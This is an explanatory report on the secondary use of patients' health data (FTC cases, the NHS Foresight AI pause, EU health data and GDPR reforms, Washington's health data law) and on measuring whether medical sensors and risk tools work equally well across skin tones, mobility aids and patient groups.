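| Product improvement | The manufacturer, and later users if the product gets better | Patients whose recordings strangers watch or hear | GDPR compatibility test and Article 9; HIPAA limits on contractors |
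| Research | Future patients, universities, companies | Patients who object to the study, or groups it stigmatises | GDPR research rules; US ethics review and HIPAA |
| Sale to advertisers or data brokers | Sellers and buyers | People whose illness or clinic visits become known | Usually explicit consent in the EU; HIPAA, the FTC and state laws in the US |
| Insurance | Insurers and customers who look healthy | People with an illness, or wrongly suspected of one | GDPR and national insurance law; US rules differ by type of insurance |
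| Policing and immigration enforcement | Investigators, and sometimes victims of crime | Suspects, bystanders and people who then avoid care | National law on warrants and official access |
| Company sale or bankruptcy | Creditors and the buyer | Customers who trusted the previous owner | GDPR still binds the buyer; US bankruptcy law and the company's privacy policy |
| Theft | Criminals | Patients exposed to fraud or blackmail | Duties to secure data and report breaches |

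Insurers already use mobility data about drivers. In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors of collecting drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and selling location and driving data without proper consent. Some of the data went to companies whose reports insurers used to set prices. The FTC's final order of January 2026 bars General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. A connected wheelchair could produce similar records. American health insurers generally cannot charge people more because they are ill, but that ban does not cover life or disability insurance.

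Police can obtain data from a medical device with a warrant, whatever the patient agreed to. In 2017 an Ohio judge let prosecutors use readings from the pacemaker of Ross Compton, whom they accused of burning down his own house. A cardiologist had doubted that Compton, given his heart record, could have packed and carried out his belongings as quickly as he said.

In 2025 US health officials began giving immigration authorities data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 20 states sued. In August Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the use of those states' data for immigration enforcement. In December he allowed officials to share basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical information. Immigration authorities may have little interest in diagnoses, and officers need an address to find somebody, so a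 rule that protects only medical details may do little for a patient who fears deportation. Some patients may stay away from hospitals as a result.

A bankruptcy can transfer health data to an owner the customers never chose. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million people. More than two dozen states tried to stop it from selling genetic data without each customer's consent. The court nevertheless approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. The sale closed in July 2025. The non-profit promised to keep the existing privacy policies and honour deletion requests, but the customers' original consent had not guaranteed that a buyer would make these promises. If a wheelchair manufacturer fails, a user would be safer if its contract with her clinic already required it to delete her data or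 hold any buyer to the same limits.

Theft can affect people who have never heard of the company that held their data. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, and the breach affected about 190 million people.

### Selling records of clinic visits

Kochava, a data broker in Idaho, sold precise location data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices. The FTC sued it in 2022. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026), the agency alleged that Kochava also collected names, home addresses and phone numbers and linked them to the locations. Those locations included reproductive health clinics, addiction recovery clinics and domestic violence shelters. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists stalking, discrimination and job loss as possible results.

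The FTC argued that Kochava's sales were unfair. It could not rely on a broken promise alone, as it had with GoodRx, because few of the people concerned would have heard of Kochava. Under American consumer law, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. A judge dismissed the first complaint in May 2023 because the FTC had not shown that injury was likely enough, then let an amended version proceed in February 2024.

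The FTC and the data broker Kochava filed a proposed settlement on 4 May 2026, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*; Notice & Comment describes it as final. Kochava and the subsidiary that took over its broker business may sell or share sensitive location data only if the person has expressly consented and the data are used to provide something that person asked for. A click obtained through a misleading screen does not count as consent. The companies must also assess their suppliers, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026). They neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Willkie, 2026).

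The case supports treating a clinic visit as sensitive even if nobody knows the diagnosis. That matters to the stroke patient, because an ordinary weather app on her phone could record the same Tuesday trips as her wheelchair. But the lawsuit took nearly four years, and the order binds only Kochava and its subsidiary. Because the case ended in a settlement, other brokers can still argue in court that their own sales are not unfair.

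### A health service's records and an AI model

In June 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, paused work on an AI model called Foresight. Researchers had trained it on de-identified data from about 57 million people in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a platform for analysing records under controlled conditions. Foresight learns to predict the next event in a medical history, much as chatbots learn to predict the next word, as the GP magazine Pulse explains.

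The objection came from family doctors. The joint IT committee of their professional bodies said it had not been told that the project was using GP data collected for Covid-19 research, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). GPs are legally responsible for these records as data controllers, and Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of GPs, said they wanted to be sure data "isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) then made its own complaint in July.

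NHS England defended Foresight as a way to transform predictive healthcare and said researchers checked its predictions against real data. A model that predicts hospital admissions after Covid could plausibly count as Covid research, but it is much harder to classify a general predictor of illness that way. NHS England's *Foresight AI* (2025), a case study last edited six weeks after the pause was reported, lists plans to go beyond Covid-related research and to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans. It is unclear whether development has resumed.

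The doctors' objection would apply even if no data leaked. Using a secure platform to keep outsiders away from patient records does not make a new use acceptable to the people who supplied the records for a different purpose. NHS England could have avoided much of the dispute by asking the GPs' committee before training began.

Distrust of this kind can deprive researchers of data. In May 2026 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, urged GPs in England to stop sharing patient data outside their practices (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*). This was partly a bargaining tactic in a dispute over the GPs' contract, but the union also argues that many data-sharing agreements may unlawfully extract records for secondary use (BMA, *GPs in England say progress made but government offer is insufficient*). The BMA also wants doctors to stay in control of the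 data in the planned single patient record, while the government expects the health department to control it (Digital Health, *BMA calls for GPs to control single patient record data*).

### The case for reuse without asking each time

Foresight's size also shows why researchers want such data. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a hospital serving 500,000 people would expect about five patients with it. Records from 57 million people would include about 570, which might be enough to learn how the disease usually progresses. Records on this scale could also help researchers study unusual combinations, such as a stroke in someone who already has Parkinson's disease.

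Asking every person about every study would be slow and expensive, and it would distort the data. If 60% agreed, the study would lose 228 of the 570 patients, probably not at random. People who have moved house, are too ill to reply or distrust the health service would be more likely to be missing, so the model might work worst for them. Some patients will have died and cannot be asked.

This is a good argument against requiring individual consent for every use, but it does not justify secrecy. A health service can publish its projects, let people opt out and ask an independent committee to review new purposes, at a much lower cost than contacting 57 million people. The argument is weaker when a company keeps most of the benefit. In the genetic screening study by Haas and colleagues, people were far less willing to share their data with companies than with universities.

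### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, which the EU created by regulation in 2025, replaces individual consent with a system of permits. It covers health records and also data from medical devices and wellness apps, so both the wheelchair and the wrist sensor may fall under it. A company that wants to build a better fall detector would go through these steps:

1. It looks in a catalogue where hospitals, manufacturers and other data holders describe their datasets.
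2. It applies to a national health data access body and explains what it needs and why.
3. The access body checks the purpose and the safeguards. If it grants a permit, the company gets anonymised data, or pseudonymised data if it can show that anonymised data would not be enough.
4. The company analyses the data in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that logs what each user does. It may take out results but no personal data.

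If a model has memorised patients' recordings, personal data could leave with the results, so someone has to test the model before the company takes it away.

Companies can apply on the same terms as universities because the regulation limits what the data can be used for. It permits teaching, improving care, and health research that benefits patients or the health system, including product development and the training and testing of AI. Only public bodies may use the data for public health, policymaking and official statistics.

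The regulation prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, set insurance or credit terms, decide on job offers, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco. These bans apply even if a patient would have agreed.

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out covers only permits that access bodies issue afterwards, so a patient's data stays in any study already under way. National law may also let public bodies use opted-out data for certain important public purposes. The regulation does not require countries to offer more specific choices, so a stroke patient who trusts universities but not companies may have to allow both or neither.

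| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | General provisions apply, while countries prepare their systems |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use begins for most data, including health records, medical devices and wellness apps. For patients' own care, countries start exchanging patient summaries and electronic prescriptions |
| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use extends to genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts, among others. Exchange for care extends to scans, test results and discharge reports |

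Until 2029, a company that wants to train AI on European patients' data must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law. The EU is now trying to change the GDPR.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital rules. The part on the AI Act is already law, but the part on the GDPR is not. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on the GDPR part on 21 October 2026.

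| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Would depend on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person | Keeps the present definition and adds an article on pseudonymised data |
| Developing and using AI | Names legitimate interest as a possible legal basis | Does the same, and refers to safeguards and the right to object |
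| Health data in AI training | A limited exception for sensitive data that remain in training material | Covers only data that got in incidentally, with a duty to delete them |

The Council's text contains a fairly narrow exception for health data. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a company may not use this exception to collect such data deliberately and must delete any it finds. Where deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception could help a chatbot developer who discovers a patient's blog post in a huge collection of web text, but a company that wants to train a gait model on stroke patients' recordings would still need to meet another Article 9 condition, such as explicit consent.

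Much therefore depends on whether a recording counts as health data. A manufacturer that did not consider its seating records health data could try to use them for AI under the new legal basis without asking the patient.

The new Article 25a on pseudonymised data could matter just as much. According to Cornelißen, such data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the person, but would become personal again if the recipient passed them to someone who can. A company working on a hospital's behalf would always be subject to the GDPR. Wheelchair fault codes without names might fall outside the GDPR for an AI developer. Gait recordings would be much harder to exclude, since a recipient might be able to match them with recordings that carry names.

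The privacy organisation noyb opposes Article 88bis, the new legal basis for AI. It argues in *AI* (2026) that companies would automatically have an overriding legitimate interest whenever they process data "in the context of AI", including data people entered decades ago. It considers the added safeguards empty because the GDPR already requires them. Its founder Max Schrems calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans".

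Cornelißen instead reads the article as still requiring a company that relies on legitimate interest to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, because that test is part of Article 6. On this reading, the article mostly confirms what many AI developers already do. The disagreement is about whether the new wording decides the outcome of the test in advance. Parliament and the Council could resolve it by adding a sentence stating that each company must still carry out the test and that people's interests can prevail.

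Even then, the right to object may come too late. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls this right "largely theoretical" once a model has learned from someone's data. A right to object before training, with enough notice to use it, would be more useful to patients.

Among supporters, Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* argues that unclear rules deter investment and have delayed AI features in Europe that users elsewhere already have. The Irish government, which chaired the Council's negotiations, expects lower compliance costs and more innovation, according to White. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, thinks the Commission was right in principle to tie the definition of personal data to whether a particular holder can identify the person. But the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the Commission's wording would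 "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

Clearer rules would help small medical companies that cannot afford much legal advice, but those rules need not favour AI over other technologies. In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for AI alone could undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

The Council's position would also relax the rules on reporting data breaches. Organisations must now report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. They would instead have 96 hours, and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. The theft of identifiable patient records would normally meet that test, but a company might decide that a leak of step counts without names did not. The regulator would then have no report it could use to check that decision.

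None of this is settled. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) describes an earlier Council draft that dropped the legal basis for AI. Governments restored it before October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. Germany's reasons included the lack of an impact assessment, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), which expected Parliament to agree its own position in February 2027. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (noyb, 2026). On 7 December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The present GDPR applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect.

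### Washington State's law for data outside HIPAA

Washington State's My Health My Data Act provides the strongest protection in the United States for health data outside HIPAA. It took effect for most companies in March 2024 and for small businesses that June. The act covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future health, including inferences a company draws from other data. It expressly includes gait patterns that can identify someone, and precise location that could suggest a person is seeking health care. A record of a wheelchair's weekly trips to a stroke clinic would very probably be covered.

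A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data for something the customer requested. It needs separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorisation to sell them, which names the buyer and expires after a year. Customers can ask for a list of the third parties that received their data. They can also have the data deleted, and the company must pass the deletion request on to those third parties.

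The act also bans anyone from tracking patients, collecting their health data or sending them related advertising by using a virtual boundary, known as a geofence, within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of a place that provides health care in person. Sending adverts to every phone that enters a stroke clinic would break this rule, even if the adverts were for shoes that make walking easier.

Patients and the attorney general can both sue under the state's consumer protection law, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on a regulator's budget. But the act does not apply to government agencies or to records covered by HIPAA. It also relies heavily on consent, despite consent's weaknesses. A Washington resident can agree to give an advertiser her step counts, whereas access bodies under the European Health Data Space could not issue a permit for advertising.

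### Controls that bind in practice

A clinic's contract with a wheelchair or sensor company should name each permitted use of patient data and forbid all others, including resale, re-identification and training models for other customers. It should require the company to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, and to delete or return the data when the contract ends or the company fails. The clinic also needs a right to inspect, because the patient has usually not signed the contract and may be unable to enforce it. A company that buys data should likewise check how the seller obtained them, as Kochava must do with its suppliers.

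Access logs record who opened a file and when. They deter curious staff only if somebody reads them, and a patient has more reason to do so than an administrator. The BMA wants the NHS App to show patients who has looked at their confidential data and why. The stroke patient would notice if a clinic she had never visited had opened her record. Logs lose most of their value once the data has been downloaded, which is a good reason to keep detailed recordings in a secure environment and have researchers analyse them there.

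Bans on re-identification also work best in such an environment, because an attempt to match patients with an outside list leaves traces there. Under the European Health Data Space, data users who re-identify patients break the law as well as the terms of their permit, and the fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR sets the same maximum for its most serious breaches.

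A fine may still cost a company less than the model is worth. In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any models or algorithms built on them. Deleting the model removes the reason for taking the data, and hospitals could require the same remedy in their contracts.

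## How to measure whether a system works equally well for different patients

A wrist sensor may fail to count a stroke patient's steps even if she understands what it does, shares only the data it needs and controls every later use. The manufacturer may not notice, because the sensor works for most customers and its average accuracy looks good. To find such failures, evaluators have to compare the sensor's performance across groups of patients and decide which errors to count. Unequal performance can result from the people in the training data, the sensor, the threshold for action, the outcome the software predicts, or access to the device.

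### Whose movements the software learned from

*Designing a Gait Recognition Algorithm for Older Adults Using Mobility Aids* (Ray, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tests a program that detects walking from a wrist sensor. The program's settings came from 20 datasets with 1,240 healthy participants, whose average age was 29 in the datasets that reported it. The researchers recorded 17 residents of American retirement communities, aged 70 or over, as they walked and did everyday tasks such as brushing their teeth.

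The program recognised 22% of the walking by people without a mobility aid, 4% by people with canes and 1% by people with rollators (wheeled walking frames). It was trained to detect strong movements at 1.4 to 2.3 steps a second, but older people often walk more slowly, and a hand that grips a rollator barely swings. The rollator group had only five people, so the exact figure means little, but the program recognised no more than 2% of the walking by any of them, which makes it useless for people like them. It also almost never mistook another activity for walking, so it would have scored very well on a test that counted only false detections.

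Rehabilitation robots may have a similar problem. Calabrò writes that their training data often come from small groups at specialised centres, with too many younger, well-resourced and less impaired patients. He gives no figure for how much this harms treatment. Recent engineering papers show how developers work around the shortage of patients. For *Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Manifold-Aware Experience Replay* (2026), researchers trained the basic model on 11 able-bodied people, then imitated a stroke patient's gait by fitting able-bodied volunteers with a knee brace. A brace reproduces a stiff leg but not weakness, poor balance or fatigue. *Personalized gait trajectory generation for lower-limb rehabilitation robots using anthropometric features* describes a model built and validated only on healthy volunteers, and acknowledges that it has not been verified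 on stroke patients' gait.

*Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait* (2025) explains that stroke survivors tire quickly, so each recording session yields less data and costs more. They also walk very differently from one another, so a model needs data from more of them.

### How well a sensor reads different bodies

Adding people to the training data does not help if the sensor misreads them. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of that light. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that England's health service had given out for home use during the Covid-19 pandemic. They compared the readings with blood samples from 903 intensive care patients and measured skin tone with an instrument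 instead of inferring it from ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

The evidence on heart rate is less consistent. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) compared a Fitbit with a chest strap while 25 young adults cycled. At rest, skin tone made no difference. During hard exercise, the Fitbit was wrong by an average of 16.5 beats a minute for people with dark skin and 3.5 for people with light skin. The groups were small and differed in other ways. For example, all eight people with light skin were women, compared with three of the nine with dark skin.

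In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) removed extreme heart rate errors, then tested whether skin pigment predicted the size of the remaining errors. It did not for an Apple or Garmin watch, and it made a difference of only about one beat a minute for a third device. But people with dark skin made up 36% of the participants and accounted for 56–62% of the extreme errors, depending on the device. Those errors affected only 1–3% of the data, but a developer who routinely deletes outliers may delete much of the evidence that a sensor works worse for one group.

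### How a threshold turns a small error into a missed patient

An oximeter error of about one percentage point can determine whether a patient seeks care. During the pandemic, England's health service told patients at home to seek medical help if their oximeter showed 94% or less. Martin and colleagues found that when a patient's true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6–62.2% of measurements for dark skin and 1.2–26.9% for light skin, depending on the oximeter model. The gap between skin tones is so wide because many patients' readings lie close to the threshold, where one extra point can move them above it.

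The same shift gave patients with darker skin fewer false alarms, so the oximeters were not less accurate for them in every respect. Martin and colleagues found no clear pattern by skin tone in root mean square error, the standard measure of oximeter accuracy. This measure combines all errors into one number, and the higher readings made the devices less accurate at low oxygen levels but sometimes more accurate at high ones. A manufacturer could therefore meet the international standard, which uses this measure, with a device that misses low oxygen in far more patients with dark skin. The percentages may differ at home, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can make the bias worse.

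### What the software treats as need

Software can also predict the wrong thing accurately. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so the program ranked them too low. At the score needed to qualify automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

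The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. New York regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that the software did not discriminate. The study became the standard example of a bad proxy, a convenient measure used in place of what matters.

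A diagnosis can be a bad proxy too. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study of sleep apnoea, in which a person repeatedly stops breathing at night. Judged against airflow measurements, scoring based on oxygen readings picked up roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white participants. If a developer trained software on diagnoses made this way, the software would learn to undercount too, and testing it against the same diagnoses would not reveal the problem.

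### Who gets the device

Most fairness tests include only people who already use a system. *Robotic versus Conventional Overground Gait Training in Subacute Stroke Survivors*, a trial in eight Italian hospitals, excluded people who were over 85, could not walk independently before their stroke, had cognitive problems that interfered with the training, or had bodies that did not fit the robots. Some of these limits protect patients, but the trial provides no evidence about how well the robots would work for the people it excluded.

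People in the UK who earn less than £19,000 are also less likely to use digital health services, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Access denied?* (2023). This makes them less likely to appear in the data those services collect, which developers use to design later services. A rehabilitation clinic can check for such gaps by comparing the patients who got a device with everyone who might have benefited. If a fifth of its stroke patients need an interpreter but hardly any of those patients receive robot training, the clinic has an access problem that testing the robot will not reveal.

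### Four ways to count errors

Suppose a clinic uses software to flag patients at high risk of falling in the next year. There are four common ways to measure whether the software works equally well for different patients, and each matters to a patient for a different reason.

| Measure | What it counts | What it means to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | Of the patients who fall, the share the tool did not flag | If she is going to fall, how likely she is to get no warning |
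| False positive rate | Of the patients who do not fall, the share the tool flagged | If she is not going to fall, how likely she is to face needless worry, appointments or restrictions |
| Positive predictive value | Of the patients the tool flagged, the share who fall | How seriously she should take a flag |
| Calibration | Whether predicted risks match what happens, so that 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk fall | Whether she can take the percentage at face value |

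Medical papers often report sensitivity, which is one minus the false negative rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. No single measure is enough. For example, a tool that gave every stroke patient the same 30% risk of falling would be perfectly calibrated if 30% of them fell, but it would not help a therapist decide whom to see first.

### A fall-risk tool in two groups

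Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients who have had a stroke, of whom 30% will fall, and 1,000 patients of the same age who have not, of whom 10% will fall. In both groups, the tool has a false negative rate of 0.2, so it flags four out of five patients who will fall, and a positive predictive value of 0.6, so three out of five patients it flags will fall.

| | Stroke patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
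| Will fall | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged, and fall | 240 | 80 |
| Not flagged, but fall | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged, but do not fall | 160 | 53 |
| False positive rate | 160 / 700 = 23% | 53 / 900 = 6% |

Among patients who aren't going to fall, stroke patients are almost four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. The clinic could defend the tool by correctly pointing out that flagged patients are equally likely to fall in either group. But a stroke patient whose ward confines her to a chair because of a wrong flag could answer, also correctly, that this happens far more often to people like her.

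The difference follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who fall, known as the base rate, and *N* the number of people in the group. The tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) people, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average, which is two wrong flags for every three correct ones when PPV is 0.6. Dividing the wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not fall gives the false positive rate, FPR:

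FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.8 = 0.229 for the stroke patients and 0.1/0.9 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.8 = 0.059 for the others.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the *p*/(1 − *p*) term in the formula can differ between them. Their false positive rates will then be equal only if their base rates are equal or the tool raises no false alarms, which makes both rates zero. A perfect predictor would therefore have equal values of all three measures in both groups. If the base rates differ and a useful tool raises some false alarms, at least one of the three measures must differ between the groups.

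Suppose the clinic insisted on equal error rates instead, with a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 15% in both groups. The tool would correctly flag 240 stroke patients and wrongly flag 105, so 70% of its flags would be right. In the other group, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 135, so only 37% would be right. A therapist who knew this would take flags in the second group less seriously, and some of the 80 people who will fall might get less attention.

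Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument during a dispute over software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for calibrated risk scores in 2016. The conflict is smaller when the groups' base rates are closer. With base rates of 12% and 10%, the tool in the example would have false positive rates of 7.3% and 5.9%, a difference many clinics could accept.

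The base rates may be wrong. If a hospital records falls from standing more reliably than falls from wheelchairs, wheelchair users will seem to fall less often than they do. If the tool correctly flags someone whose fall nobody recorded, a test would count that as a false alarm. Even an accurate base rate can reflect an injustice, such as unsafe housing, that a statistical correction will not remove.

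### Which measure suits which decision

For a fall alarm, the first measure to check should be the false negative rate, the share of real falls it misses. *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults* (Rice, Peeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who use wheelchairs or scooters spend an average of nine minutes on the ground after a fall, and that 80% need help to get up. A manufacturer should show that its alarm catches enough falls in each group of patients.

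False alarms still matter, since people stop wearing a device that keeps bothering them. The number of false alarms per person per week is more informative than a percentage, which can make them look negligible. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a system that checks every minute whether to sound an alarm would raise about ten false alarms a week.

For a referral to a falls clinic, calibration and positive predictive value are more useful, because the clinic wants patients with the same risk to get the same offer, whatever their group. An unequal false positive rate is easier to accept if a wrong flag leads only to an hour's assessment, but it is a serious problem if staff respond to a flag by forbidding the patient to walk alone.

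Rationing therapy is the hardest case because giving a place to one patient takes it from another. Before comparing error rates, the clinic has to decide whether to predict need, likely improvement or something else. If it selects patients by predicted improvement, it might keep choosing those with mild strokes, and if it selects them by predicted need, it might choose those whom the therapy cannot help. It can then repeat the test from the 2019 study and compare patients from different groups who have the same score. If one group is consistently sicker, or gains more from therapy, the score is ranking that group too low. The clinic should also check, for each group, what share of the patients who would benefit from therapy miss out on it.

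Healthcare professionals in Scotland use a risk score called SPARRA, along with their own judgement, to decide who might benefit from preventive care. Researchers examined its performance by age, sex, deprivation, ethnicity and rural location. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, they found a tension between the best overall performance and equal performance across groups. The institute says their work suggests that patients and the public should help decide how to balance the two.

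### Why disability resists simple grouping

A test that compares disabled people with everyone else can miss most of what goes wrong. In *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor*, Özel, Yakşi and colleagues (2026) asked 42 adults aged 51 to 80 to walk with various aids while wearing an Apple Watch on the wrist and a pedometer at the waist. A physiotherapist counted their steps. The participants could all walk independently, so the results may differ for people who need these aids every day.

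| Walking condition | Error of the wrist device | Error of the waist device |
|---|---|---|
| Six-minute walk without an aid | +1.9% | +4.4% |
| Six-minute walk with a forearm crutch | −9.5% | +2.2% |
| Six-minute walk with a rolling walker | −36.4% | +4.3% |
| Treadmill at 1.6 km/h | −16.3% | −44.8% |

The waist device was much better for people using a rolling walker but much worse for people walking very slowly, and many patients are in both groups. A clinic that averaged the results for all "people with mobility problems" could pick the wrong device for either group. Diagnosis is also an unreliable guide. *Criterion Validity of a Consumer Wearable for Step Counting* tested a Fitbit on 14 people with lung cancer, which is not a disease of movement. At speeds below 0.6 metres a second, the Fitbit counted an average of only 12 of every 25 steps.

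One person can belong to several groups. A stroke patient might switch between a stick and a wheelchair, wear her sensor on her weaker arm, and walk faster in six months than she does now. Testing the system on "stroke patients" or "wheelchair users" would only partly show how well it works for her.

Narrower categories distinguish patients more precisely, but the groups soon become too small to give reliable results. Of the 83 participants in *Real-World Gait Detection Using a Wrist-Worn Inertial Sensor*, only 10 used a walking aid, so splitting them into users of canes, crutches and rollators would leave very few in each group. If a detector catches 18 of 20 falls by people with rollators, its true success rate for falls in that group could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 97%.

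*Disability and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Vogt, 2025) reviewed 66 papers and found that only 17 discussed disability at any length. Group fairness compares results across groups, while individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Vogt reports an argument that individual fairness suits disabled people better. It avoids crude categories, but somebody still has to decide what makes two people similar. For a step counter, this is fairly clear, because walking speed, arm swing and the use of a walking aid affect the signal much more than the diagnosis does. For access to therapy, people disagree about which similarities should count.

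A reasonable approach for movement sensors is to report results by speed and type of aid, and to publish the worst individual results as well as the averages. Developers can find out what causes failures by asking disabled people to help design the tests, as Vogt recommends. She also prefers recording disability to ignoring it, because developers cannot correct an error that the data do not show. Recording disability means collecting sensitive information, which data protection law restricts.

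### Better samples and new settings

In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to improve the samples used to test pulse oximeters by recommending that manufacturers include at least ten people, at least two of them with dark skin. Few manufacturers seem to have given this guidance much attention. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the FDA's summaries of the oximeters it had cleared since 2016 contained any term related to race, ethnicity or skin colour.

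The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft of new guidance and is also non-binding. According to MedTech Dive, it recommends at least 150 participants, divided into three groups by skin tone, with at least a quarter of participants in each. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency put the final version on its second-tier list for the coming year in October 2026.

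A larger sample can reveal a bias but not remove it, and the pass mark matters as much as the sample size. Martin and colleagues point out that the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points between people with very different skin tones. This is at the upper end of the differences they found, and differences of that size caused many more missed cases.

Recalibrating a program, or changing its settings to suit its users, can greatly improve its performance when the sensor picks up the signal. Ray and colleagues, for example, adjusted their walking detector to accept weaker movements and a wider range of step rates.

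| Mobility aid | Walking detected before | Walking detected after | Other activities correctly ignored before | Other activities correctly ignored after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 72% | 99% | 71% |
| Cane | 4% | 64% | 99% | 80% |
| Rollator | 1% | 84% | 100% | 76% |

The new settings made the detector useful for people whose walking it had missed, but it now misclassifies about a quarter of other activity as walking. Brushing teeth and washing hands involve similar back-and-forth movements. This error rate may be acceptable for checking whether somebody has become much less active, but it would make the detector a poor basis for telling a patient that she has reached her daily step target.

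*IMU-based gait analysis methods* notes that programs trained on healthy adults consistently overestimate the speed of slow walkers. Specialised software can be more accurate. The paper describes a program built for frail older people with severe muscle loss, which measured speed with a typical error of 0.08 metres a second, even for people walking slower than 0.5 metres a second.

Manufacturers built the fall detectors now on sale for falls from a standing position, so detecting falls from wheelchairs requires a new design, according to *Designing for the Intersection of Aging and Disability*. Rice and colleagues developed an algorithm for wheelchair users and report more than 99% accuracy. A buyer should also ask for its false negative rate, the share of falls it misses, because falls are so rare that a detector that never raised an alarm would be right almost all the time.

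### Different thresholds or a different sensor

A clinic that cannot replace its sensors could use a different threshold for each group. If an oximeter reads one point too high for patients with dark skin, the clinic could ask them to call at 95% instead of 94%. This would catch more people with low oxygen but also cause more false alarms. But Martin and colleagues found that the error varied with the device, the exact skin tone and the patient's oxygen level, so they could not derive one rule from their results. They advise clinicians to give trends more weight than single readings, especially for patients with darker skin. A patient whose reading drops from 98% to 95% has a reason to call, and the clinic does not need to classify her skin tone to recognise it.

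Group thresholds can also do harm if the clinic chooses the wrong measure. In the fall-risk example, the clinic would have to raise the threshold for stroke patients to bring their false positive rate down from 23% to 6%. It would then wrongly flag about 40 of them instead of 160, but unless it also improved the tool, it would probably miss more than 60 of those who are going to fall. Stroke patients are the group with the most falls, and they would get fewer warnings so that their false positive rate matched that of other patients.

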